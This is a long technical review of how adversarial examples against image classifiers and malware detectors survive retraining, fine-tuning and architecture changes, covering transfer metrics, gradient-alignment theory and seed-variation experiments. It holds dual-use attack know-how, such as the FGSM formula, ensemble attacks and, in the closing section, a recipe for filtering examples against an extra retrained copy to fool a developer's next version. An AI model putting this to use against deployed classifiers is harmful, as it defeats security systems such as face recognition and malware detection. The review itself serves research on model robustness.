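# How quickly adversarial examples lose effect across retrained model versions

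## What changes when a classifier is updated, and how the survival of an attack is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known case, the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person would still see a panda. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, reprints both images. Such attacks predate that picture, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to 2004 for spam filters and 2013 for deep neural networks.

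An attacker usually builds an adversarial example against one particular model, called the source model. When developers replace that model, its successor may or may not make the same mistake. How many old examples keep working depends on what the successor has in common with the source model. The figure a study reports also depends a good deal on its counting method.

Inception v3, an image classifier, can serve as the example. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained it on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and it labelled 78.4% of the test photographs correctly. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. From the weights the attacker can compute the input gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the model's loss (its measure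 of error) fastest. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one step in that direction:

altered image = original + ε · sign(input gradient)

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change any pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other papers write a budget of 16 as 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM left the classifier wrong on 63% to 69% of photographs for budgets between 2 and 32. A slower method, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, fooled it on more than 99%.

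FGSM is an untargeted attack, which aims to make the model assign any wrong label. The slower method is a targeted attack, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label, here the one the model considers least likely. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless counted any misclassification as a success for both methods, so all their figures measure untargeted success.

Updating a classifier reduces what an attacker knows about the model in use. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of a system, from black-box attacks, made with little or none. Between them are "gray-box" attacks, such as those by an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who has the old model's weights has white-box access to that model but only gray-box access to its successor, though they often still know a lot about it.

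### Four kinds of successor

Engineers must keep retraining malware detectors because new malware appears so fast, while in image tagging a better network design may be reason enough to replace a classifier (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*). *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) lists what determines a finished model: its architecture (the layout of the network), the training method, the training data and the starting weights. Updates differ in which of these they keep.

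| Successor | Architecture | Training data | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | same | same | new, random |
| Fine-tuned | same | same, extended or new | those of the old model |
| Fresh data | usually same | new | new, unless the developer also fine-tunes |
| Changed architecture | new | often the same | new |

The random seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing it and retraining from scratch hardly affects accuracy, but it does change individual answers. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier, that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4% of all the photographs. If the disagreements split evenly, 5.2% of all the photographs are ones that the first copy got right and the second gets wrong,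 even without an attack. Yan and colleagues call these new mistakes negative flips. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the much better ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on 3% of the photographs.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model from its current weights. The successor begins as an exact copy of the old model, and how far it moves depends on how long and how hard the developer trains it. Shared initialization is a looser relation that also includes two models that began from the same weights without either descending from the other. It is common because many teams start from public pretrained weights. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, all starting from networks pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition. A developer who retrains such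 a detector with a new seed may well start again from the same pretrained weights rather than from scratch.

Fresh data can also mean several things. The smallest change is to draw a second sample from the same source. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, training the attacked model on 5,900 images of handwritten digits and the attacker's stand-in on 5,900 different ones. Retraining a malware detector on this year's files is a larger change, because the files in circulation have changed. Relabelling old data changes the labels but not the inputs.

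When an update changes the architecture, the old weights usually do not fit the new network, so the two models share at most their data and parts of their training method. *Adversarial Examples (2017)*, a survey, ranks transfer between networks of one architecture trained on different data as the easiest, followed by transfer between architectures and then between tasks. It has no level for fine-tuned descendants. Transfer between architectures can be only modestly harder than transfer within one. In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy trained with another seed, and 47% fooled Inception v4.

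Few real updates fit one row of the table. A company may add six months of data, switch to a larger network and change the training recipe in a single release. Replaying old attacks on the new model then shows how many still work, but not which change stopped the others.

### Counting the attacks that survive

The usual measure is the transfer rate, the fraction of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool its successor. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this the fooling rate. For the denominator, Kurakin and colleagues counted only those of 1,000 photographs that the source model classified correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it.

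The raw success rate is a cruder measure, the share of all the images the attacker altered that the successor gets wrong. Kurakin and colleagues reported both numbers for two copies of Inception v3 with different seeds and a budget of 16.

| Attack method | Transfer rate | Raw success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative (many steps, untargeted) | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class (many steps, targeted) | 13% | 32% |

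With FGSM, the transfer rate is higher than the raw rate, because FGSM fails on about a third of the photographs even against its own source model, and the raw rate includes those failures in its denominator. In the last row, the raw rate is much higher, at 32% compared with a transfer rate of about one in eight. An Inception v3 model misclassifies roughly 22% of photographs without any attack, so most of that 32% is ordinary error, and the raw rate overstates how many attacks survived a change of seed.

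Even the transfer rate flatters the attack a little, since it leaves in the photographs that the source model had right and the successor would have got wrong anyway. Suppose an attacker has 900 altered photographs, each of which version 1 labelled correctly before the alteration and labels wrongly now. The developer installs version 2, which misclassifies 315 of the altered photographs. The transfer rate is 315/900, or 35%. Now run the 900 unaltered originals through version 2. It gets 45 of them wrong, and 40 of those 45 are among the 315. The attack deserves no credit for these, so all 45 leave the denominator and the 40 leave the numerator:

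corrected rate = (315 − 40) / (900 − 45) = 275/855 ≈ 32%

Subtracting version 2's 5% error rate (45/900) from 35% gives 30%, which is too low. The subtraction counts all 45 misclassified photographs as false successes, although version 2 labels the altered copies of five of them correctly, and it leaves the 45 in the denominator.

Three percentage points matter little when a third of the attacks survive, but far more when few do. In Yan and colleagues' ResNet-152 pair, the second copy misclassified about 6.6% of the photographs that the first classified correctly (5.2 out of 78.3). If the two Inception copies differed as much and those errors persisted after the alteration, about half of the 13% in the table would be ordinary mistakes, and the corrected rate would be nearer 7%. This estimate is rough because it uses a number from a different network, but it is a reason to distrust low transfer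 rates reported without a check on the unaltered originals.

Other papers measure transferability differently. Mamede and colleagues count only images that the target model classified correctly before the alteration, which removes its ordinary errors, but they do not require that the example fooled the source model. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks (2021)* divides the success rate on the unknown model by the success rate on the known one. This score can exceed 1, and it can equal 1 even if the two models fail on different images. Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target model's loss on the altered input, which can rise or fall without changing the predicted label. The same term can also have two definitions within one paper. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as Q/P in their text, but in their glossary as the percentage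 of images that the target model misclassifies.

Whether an attack survives an update also depends on its goal. If version 1 classifies the altered panda as a gibbon and version 2 classifies it as a bear, an untargeted attack has survived because it only needed to cause an error, while a targeted attack that had to produce "gibbon" has failed. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions (2020)* therefore reports two transfer rates, one for examples that still cause some error and one for examples that still cause the chosen error. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet (2021)*, targeted transfer on ImageNet succeeds far less often than untargeted transfer, and many studies report only the untargeted kind.

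A transfer rate means little without the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attack may alter each image. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, because nearly all that could fool it already did, but the number that also fooled the second model rose by more than 20%. An attacker who expects an update therefore has a reason to alter images more than is needed to fool the current model.

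### Replaying old examples and making new ones

In a replay test, evaluators run a fixed set of old adversarial examples through the updated classifier. This directly tests whether old attacks lose their effect. It fits an attacker who has already released the altered inputs or does not want to make new ones.

A more active attacker uses the old model to make new examples, treating it as a substitute for the successor, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker can keep these examples from depending on the substitute's quirks in several ways. One is to push the image well past the point at which the old model's answer changes. Demontis and colleagues favour this over the smallest change that works, since examples that a model misclassifies with high confidence tend to transfer better. Another is to require that the example keep working when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled.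 A third is an ensemble attack, in which the attacker trains several models and looks for one input that fools them all. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System (2025)* tests the ensemble attack against a developer who publishes one model and deploys a copy retrained with a different seed. Each extra model that the attacker trained raised the transfer rate, until it came close to the success rate of an attack on the deployed model itself.

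An attack's measured success can depend heavily on how resourceful the attacker is assumed to be. Mamede and colleagues found that, averaged over all possible source models, examples from one standard suite of attacks fooled a detector 7.21% of the time, while examples built to withstand small rotations, shifts and noise fooled it 19.52% of the time. When they instead used the most effective source and attack for each image, excluding sources that had the target's backbone network or its complete set of manipulated training images, the success rate rose to 64.48%. That figure is an upper bound for their pool of models, because a real attacker would not know in advance which example would work best.

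A third kind of test attacks each version from scratch. Angioni and colleagues do this with white-box access to both models, then count the images for which the search found an adversarial example against the new model but not the old one. This shows where an update has made a classifier weaker, but not whether an old attack still works, since the inputs used against the two versions are different.

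### Speed per training step, per version or per month

Studies measure how quickly adversarial examples lose effect in at least three units, the finest of which is the training step. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples (2019)* saved a model at the end of each of three consecutive epochs (full passes through the training data) and tested adversarial examples made on these snapshots against the model one epoch later. For comparison, it used three models trained in the same way from different seeds. Examples from one epoch kept some of their strength in later ones. The later model is the same network after a little more training, so this kind of update is closer to fine-tuning than to a new release.

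A second unit for measuring an attack's survival is the version. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning (2024)*, a developer installs a new version each time the current one leaks, and the attacker keeps every earlier version to build the next attack. The natural measure in this setting is a compound transfer rate, the transfer rate of attacks made with access to all the earlier versions. Because a version is replaced only when it leaks, ten versions might last a decade or a week.

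Defenders would most like to know how adversarial examples lose effect over calendar time, but researchers measure this least. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition (2021)* comes close to measuring it. The paper takes a set of adversarial examples made on four ImageNet classifiers from around 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tests them on more recent classifiers, listed by the year each design first appeared. Because a model does not change with time unless someone retrains it, the years stand in for everything designers changed in the meantime, above all the architectures.

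Most of the experiments measure an attack's survival across a single replacement, so they don't show how survival changes over successive versions. They also tend to use few pairs of models, even though the results depend partly on the random seeds of both the source model and its successor. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability? (2021)* isolated part of this variation by building two source models that differed only in their random weights and attacking both with identical settings. Its other experiments indicated that it is hard to predict whether a specific alteration will fool a given target.

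The survival rate after one update does not determine how survival will change over later updates. In the worked example, 275 attacks survived the first update. If the second update stopped attacks independently of the first, about 88 of them would survive both. If the 275 instead exploit something that every version learns from the data, nearly all of them might. The shape of the survival curve also depends on how each new version is trained. When versions 2 and 3 are both retrained from scratch on the same data, with different seeds, neither is closer to version 1 than the other. Attacks made against version 1 should therefore fool both at the same rate on average, so the curve drops once and then stays flat. In a chain of fine-tuned versions, each starting from the last, the model can move further from version 1 with every release, so a gradual decline is at least possible.

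## Theory: what shared data and shared starting weights carry over

An adversarial example made for an old model still works on its successor if the same change to the input shifts the successor's output far enough to cause an error. When the change is small, a short calculation can estimate the size of that shift.

### How much damage an old attack does to a new model

Demontis and colleagues treat the successor's loss as a straight line near the unaltered input x. If the attacker adds a change δ, then

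successor's loss at x + δ ≈ successor's loss at x + δ · g_new

Here g_new is the successor's input gradient, and the dot means multiplying two lists of pixel values entry by entry and adding up the products. The attacker cannot compute g_new and has to use the old model's gradient, g_old. Suppose the perturbation budget ε limits the length of δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm). The change that hurts the old model most then has length ε and points along g_old. Putting that change into the formula gives

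rise in the successor's loss ≈ ε · |g_new| · cos θ

where |g_new| is the length of the successor's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. At 1, the old attack does as much damage as a white-box attack on the successor. At 0 it does none, to this approximation, and below 0 it makes the successor surer of the right answer.

The cosine between the two gradients depends on what the two versions have in common, but the length |g_new| depends only on the new version. A developer can shrink this length with stronger regularization, a training penalty that favours smoother functions. Old attacks then do less damage even if the two gradients still point the same way.

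Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on images of 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each pair of classifiers, they divided the second classifier's error rate under an attack made against the first by its error rate under an attack made against itself. This ratio correlated with the gradient alignment at 0.91. For Android malware, where the attacks changed a few features of a program instead of every pixel of an image, the correlation was 0.69.

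In some of their pairs of digit classifiers, both classifiers used the same algorithm and settings but shared no training images, which amounts to retraining a model on entirely new data.

| Classifier | Alignment, weak regularization | Alignment, strong regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.18 | 0.47 |
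| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Two random directions in 784-dimensional pixel space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so even the lowest figure is well above chance. But the same change of data leaves one linear classifier's gradient nearly intact and preserves very little of another's. How much an update weakens an attack therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on what the developer replaced.

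The formula describes one step along the gradient at x. An attack with many steps may end at a local maximum of the old model's loss that no other model shares, not even one trained by the same method on another sample. To gauge this risk, Demontis and colleagues measured how much the loss at a given point varies between source models trained on different samples. Source models with a less variable loss produced attacks that transferred better. The linear approximation also gets worse as the change to x grows, and attackers who expect an update have reason to make large changes. The formula is better for judging which pairs of versions share attacks than for predicting a transfer rate.

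### The shared subspace of about 25 dimensions

The cosine compares one direction with another, but an input usually has many directions along which a small change causes an error. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts them by looking for perpendicular changes that all raise the source model's loss. If k perpendicular directions share the gradient equally, each has a cosine of 1/√k with it, so the effect along each direction weakens as k grows, which limits how many there can be.

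On MNIST, with changes limited to an L2 length of 5, they found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected source network. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Each of the 44 raised the loss only about 15% as much as a step along the gradient, but this was still enough to fool the source network. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the source network 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time. An old attack can therefore succeed against a successor model without closely following that model's gradient. Because the two networks had different depths, they could not have shared a full set of starting weights, so the overlap must come mostly from the data and the common design.

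The figure of 25 depends on the models tested. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated the test with two convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images, they found about 15 directions on the source model and only about 2 that transferred. The budget of 5 was also large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a 4 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 2.83 apart, so a change of length 5 is sometimes more than enough to turn one digit into another.

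Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries, the places where the predicted label changes. The boundaries were 0.32 apart on average along adversarial directions. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, widened the gap to 0.63, still too little to stop transfer. But two models can both be accurate and easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples. On a version of MNIST that Tramèr and colleagues altered to show this, attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

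### What a linear model keeps from its starting weights

None of this separates shared data from shared starting weights. A linear model does so exactly. Its score for an input x is w · x, where w is the list of weights, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Take half the average squared error as the loss, with y as the target for each input. One step is then

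new w = w − η · average of (w · x − y) x

where η is the learning rate, or step size. The correction is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore move the weights only within the span of the data, the set of points that one can reach by scaling and adding training inputs. Any part of w at right angles to the span stays at its starting value for ever. A model with more weights than training examples always has such a part.

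A model with two weights is trained on the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (−1, 0) with target −1. The second coordinate is 0 in both inputs, so they don't constrain the second weight. If the starting weights are (0, 2), training brings the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 2. Fine-tuning this model on the same data changes nothing, while retraining from the starting weights (0, −1.5) gives (1, −1.5). All three models fit the training data perfectly. An attacker then alters the input (1, 0), whose correct label is positive.

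| Model | Final weights | Score on (1, 0) | After the change (0, −0.6) | After the change (−1.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, started at (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuned from the original | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Retrained from (0, −1.5) | (1, −1.5) | 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The change (0, −0.6) exploits the inherited weight. It flips the predictions of the original model and its fine-tuned descendant, but it makes the retrained model more confident in the right answer. The change (−1.1, 0) exploits the weight that the data determined and flips all three predictions, but it has to be nearly twice as long. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that fools the current model will therefore rely on the inherited weight, and the attack will fail once the model is retrained from a new seed.

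Gradient alignment gives the same verdict. Demontis and colleagues use −y times the score as the loss for these attacks, which makes the input gradient a multiple of w. The alignment is then 1 between the original and its descendant and about −0.5 between the original and the retrained model. The minus sign is an accident of having only one untouched direction. With thousands of them, two independent random starts are almost at right angles to each other, and the alignment between two seeds comes to roughly

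cos θ ≈ a² / (a² + b²)

where a is the length of the part of the weights that the data determined and b is the length of the inherited part. If a = 1 and b = 2, as in the original model above, the alignment is 0.2. To bring a score of 1 down to zero, an attack along the old model's gradient needs a length of 0.45 against that model or its descendant, and 2.24 against a model with a new seed. An attack straight along the learned part needs a length of 1 against any of them. Averaging the gradients of several source models with different seeds cancels most of their inherited parts, which is one reason why ensemble attacks transfer better.

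The learned part can also stay similar when the training sample changes. Goodfellow's lecture shows two logistic regressions, also linear classifiers, trained on different subsets of the 3s and 7s in MNIST. Their weights are similar, so they share adversarial examples.

### How fast the inherited part fades

Most developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It multiplies the inherited part by (1 − ηλ) a step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. With the common values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995, and the half-life is

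ln 2 / (0.1 × 0.0005) ≈ 13,900 steps

For 50,000 images in batches of 128, that is about 35 passes through the data. The decay also shrinks the learned part, but training on the data counteracts this, so the first weight in the example settles at 0.9995 instead of 1.

If the developer fine-tunes the finished model (1, 2) with this decay, the change (0, −0.6) stops working after some 3,650 steps, when the second weight falls below about 1.67. The change (0, −1.2) works for about 17,500 steps. Each doubling of the change makes it work for one more half-life. A lower learning rate also makes it work for longer. At η = 0.001, a hundred times lower, the half-life is almost 1.4 million steps.

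New data can be far quicker. Add two training inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with target 1. The second feature now varies while the label stays the same, so training has a reason to push the second weight to zero. At η = 0.1 it shrinks by 5% a step, for a half-life of about 14 steps, and the change (0, −0.6) fails after four. Both cases follow one rule. Compare two linear models that train on the same data from different starting weights. Along any principal direction of the data (one of the perpendicular axes along which statisticians split up its variation), the gap between them shrinks at each step by the factor

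1 − η(s + λ)

where s is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. Where the data vary a good deal, the starting weights soon cease to matter. Where the data hardly vary at all, only weight decay removes them.

Real images have many directions of the second kind. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 153 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST's 784 pixels. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold that share. In the remaining directions s is small but seldom exactly zero, so a linear model of such images would lose most of its inherited part slowly.

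### Where deep networks depart from the linear model

Two linear models trained on the same data from different starting weights would agree on every input in the span of that data, but the two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on about a tenth of ordinary test photographs. An attack on a deep network therefore loses some of its effect when the seed changes, even along directions in which the data vary.

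The attacker also has less assurance that an adversarial example will survive fine-tuning. In a fully connected network, the linear rule still holds for the first layer, since each correction to a neuron's weights is again a sum of training inputs. But fine-tuning also changes the later layers, which determine how the untouched weights affect the output, so it could weaken or reverse that effect. Convolutional networks may have no untouched weights in the first layer, because their filters are applied to small patches, often 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and patches from real photographs vary in all 27 dimensions.

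Melamed and colleagues extend the argument from the linear case to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights, while the output weights have random signs and stay fixed. All the data lie in a flat subspace. As in the linear model, training never changes the part of each neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace, and the network's input gradient has a large component in those perpendicular directions.

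They also prove that an attack exists. Its direction is the sum of the untouched parts of the weights of neurons with negative output weights, minus the same sum for neurons with positive output weights. With high probability, a push along this direction raises the activity of the negative neurons that are already active and does not raise that of the positive ones, so a long enough push turns a positive output negative. A push in the opposite direction turns a negative output positive. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the sign and length of the push vary.

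Melamed and colleagues do not compare successive versions, but their result implies that two networks have the same weak direction if they start from the same weights and output signs and train on data in the subspace. This holds even if neither network descends from the other and they share no training examples, because the direction depends only on the starting weights and output signs. A new seed gives a new direction, which is almost at right angles to the old one when there are many dimensions outside the subspace. Weight decay shrinks the bound on the gradient outside the subspace by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per step, as in the linear model.

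The proof of the attack requires the dimensions outside the data to outnumber the hidden neurons by a factor of several hundred. For images of 784 pixels, this allows a hidden layer of at most three neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this requirement to their proof technique, and their result on the gradient does not need it. In their experiments with a three-layer network on MNIST images compressed to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made attacks outside the data subspace harder and left attacks within it almost unchanged. They leave open whether anything similar holds when the data lie on a curved surface, as photographs presumably do.

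### Fragile features that many models learn

The part of the linear model that the data determine has a counterpart in the best-known explanation of transfer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Different models learn similar patterns, so a change that misleads one model by reversing them also misleads the others.

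"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who can make a small change δ to each input can push the average of y · f(x + δ) below zero. Ordinary training rewards useful features equally, whether or not they are robust. In a classifier that recognizes dogs, a floppy ear might be a useful feature that survives such changes, while a faint texture common in photographs of dogs might not.

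In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. All the images of one class received the same wrong label. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. Because the visible contents of the training images were paired with the wrong labels, the network must have learned the right associations from the alterations.

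In another version, they chose the wrong labels at random, and accuracy was higher. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations in that version also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version with fixed wrong labels does not have this weakness, because its robust features are paired with the wrong class and should lower accuracy.

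To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. This correlation rests on only five points, but its direction matches the theory. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that robust and non-robust features are entangled rather than cleanly separate, and used this finding to build targeted attacks that transfer well.

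The account implies that some attacks will still work after a developer retrains the model with a new seed or on a fresh sample from the same source, because the patterns they exploit are common to the whole source. The attacks should lose their effect when the data change enough that the patterns no longer predict the label, or when a new training method stops the model from relying on those patterns.

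Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this explanation is incomplete. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the model to attack, and ten more copies from new random weights. He then searched for image changes that made the attacked model give a chosen wrong label while the ten copies still gave the right one. He tested the results on another ResNet-18 not used in the search, counting only cases where it gave the same chosen label. He compared this method with PGD, a standard attack that takes many small steps.

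| Attack and limit on the change | Success on the attacked model | Success on a newly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, at most 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 length at most 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own examples, the new network got only 2.5% to 2.8% of ordinary photographs right, so his alterations held nothing that helps with real images. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took the failure to transfer as support for their view, since the examples without useful features were the ones that worked on only one model. On this reading the two sides hardly disagree. Nakkiran proved that purely model-specific attacks exist, and the success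 of PGD on new models shows that an ordinary attack also contains much that is not specific to one model.

In the linear model, a search like Nakkiran's would find the inherited part of a model's gradient, because subtracting the average gradient of many independently seeded models cancels the learned part. If deep networks worked the same way, his examples would fail on every retrained successor but still work on fine-tuned ones. His results support the first prediction, but he tested only retrained networks. The second prediction is far from certain, because a seed also fixes the order of the training data, and a network's quirks may depend as much on that order as on its starting weights.

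Overfitting can also create weak spots. Nakkiran built a task in which a model must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, but changes of 0.01 fooled a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorized the wrong labels. Such weak spots depend on which examples were mislabeled, so in principle they could persist when a model is retrained on the same data with a new seed and disappear when it is retrained on a fresh sample.

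### One drop or a steady decline

If a developer retrains every version from scratch on the same data, changing only the seed, the versions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Any adversarial examples made on version 1 therefore have the same expected transfer rate to version 2 as to version 10. The measured rates will differ a little because the seeds differ, but they have no trend, so the defender gains nothing by waiting longer.

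This holds for deep networks as well as linear ones, because it doesn't depend on how they learn. It also holds when each version has its own fresh sample, if every sample is drawn independently from the same unchanging source, though the level after the drop may then be lower. It fails if that source changes between releases. It also fails if each training set contains the previous ones, because version 1's data then makes up more of version 2's training set than of version 10's. It covers only attacks made from version 1. Researchers have separately analysed, for support vector machines, an attacker who collects each version as it leaks.

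The transfer rate can stay flat across retrained versions even if different examples succeed each time. Let p be the chance that a particular example fools a freshly retrained version. The transfer rate is the average of p, and the share of examples that fool two given retrained versions is the average of p². The average of p² is never less than the square of the average of p, and it is larger whenever p varies between examples. An example that has fooled one retrained version is therefore at least as likely to fool the next as an untried example from the same batch, and usually more likely.

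When each version is fine-tuned from the one before it, the versions are no longer equivalent, because version 2 is one round of training away from version 1 and version 10 is nine. In the linear model with weight decay and 5,000 steps per release, the change (0, −0.6) fails at the first update and the change (0, −1.2) at the fourth, while (−1.1, 0) works against every version. A mixed batch of old attacks would therefore lose effect gradually, down to the level that the shared data support. This gradual decline is not guaranteed in general. Without weight decay, and with new data that do not vary along the inherited directions, old attacks on the linear model lose none of their effect. A few new examples that do vary along those directions can remove the inherited weakness within a single release.

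## Experiments with the same training data and a new random seed

Researchers who retrain a classifier on the same data with a new seed have measured transfer rates from zero to above 80%. Only the seed changes in each retraining, so most of this variation must come from differences in the attacks, the tasks and the definition of success.

### Two copies of Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between their two copies of Inception v3 in both directions. They also trained a version with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. The first three columns give the transfer rates at a budget of 16.

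| Attack method | First copy to second | Second copy to first | First copy to version with new activation function | Between seeds at budget 8 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 58% | 58% | at most 47% |
| Basic iterative | 46% | 41% | 45% | at most 39% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 13% | 15% | 13% | at most 11% |

The last column follows from their finding that doubling the budget from 8 to 16 increases successes on the second model by more than 20%, but on the source model by less than 1%. The rate at 8 was therefore at most 84% (1.01/1.2) of the rate at 16.

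The gaps between the two directions could be sampling error, since each FGSM figure is based on only about 430 examples. Changing the activation function as well as the seed made no further difference.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counts an adversarial example as successful only if the correct label is missing from the model's top five predictions. FGSM's success rate fell only from 56% to 50%, but the basic iterative method's rate fell from 46% to 15%. On the second copy, the iterative examples often moved the correct label out of first place but left it in the top five.

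### One hundred retrained targets

Testing adversarial examples on one retrained copy of a model cannot show how much their success depends on which copy the developer releases. For *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 copies of VGG-19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. They used one copy, the source model, to make 100 different adversarial examples from each of 100 photographs, then tried all 10,000 on each of the other 100 copies. A similar experiment on MNIST used a smaller network and 100,000 examples. Their attack moves along the source model's decision boundary, so the examples only just fool the source model.

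| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average untargeted transfer rate | 8% | 36% |
| Average targeted transfer rate | 2% | 23% |
| Standard deviation across all examples | 18 points | 45 points |
| Average standard deviation among examples from one image | 2 points | 19 points |

A targeted success here means that the target model gave the same wrong label as the source model. Nearly two-thirds of the successes on CIFAR-10 were targeted, as were a quarter of those on MNIST.

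Individual examples varied widely around these averages. For most MNIST images, the examples fooled few or none of the targets, but for a handful they fooled 80 or more of the 100 on average. The choice of image mattered more than the choice of alteration. On CIFAR-10, though, two alterations of the same photograph could fool quite different sets of targets.

The seed of the source model matters too. Katzir and Elovici compared two source models by checking whether matching examples had the same result on each target. The results agreed in 80% of cases for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones, but mostly because both examples failed. Agreement fell to 27% and 14% once Katzir and Elovici excluded the examples that fooled no target.

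About 73% of the matching pairs must have failed everywhere for the untargeted figure to fall that far. That means at most about 17% of the attacks in this experiment succeeded, compared with 36% in the earlier one. Only the random seeds and the choice of photographs had changed, so a transfer rate measured with a single source model and 100 photographs can easily be off by a factor of two.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that someone who doesn't know a target's weights cannot predict whether a particular example will fool it. They have in mind an attacker who would not accept even a 20% chance of detection, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition. The conclusion holds for that attacker, since almost no example fooled every target.

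Their own figures suggest that a less cautious attacker can predict a good deal. Let p be the share of targets that an example fools. If an example has already fooled one retrained copy, its chance of fooling another is the average of p² divided by the average of p. The average of p² equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean, so for CIFAR-10

chance of fooling a second copy = (0.45² + 0.36²) / 0.36 ≈ 0.92

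For MNIST the same calculation gives about 0.49, up from 0.08. An attacker who has the training data could train one extra copy, discard every example that fails on it, and expect most of the remaining CIFAR-10 examples to work on the developer's next retrained version. The calculation uses rounded summary figures from one source model, so 92% is a rough estimate.

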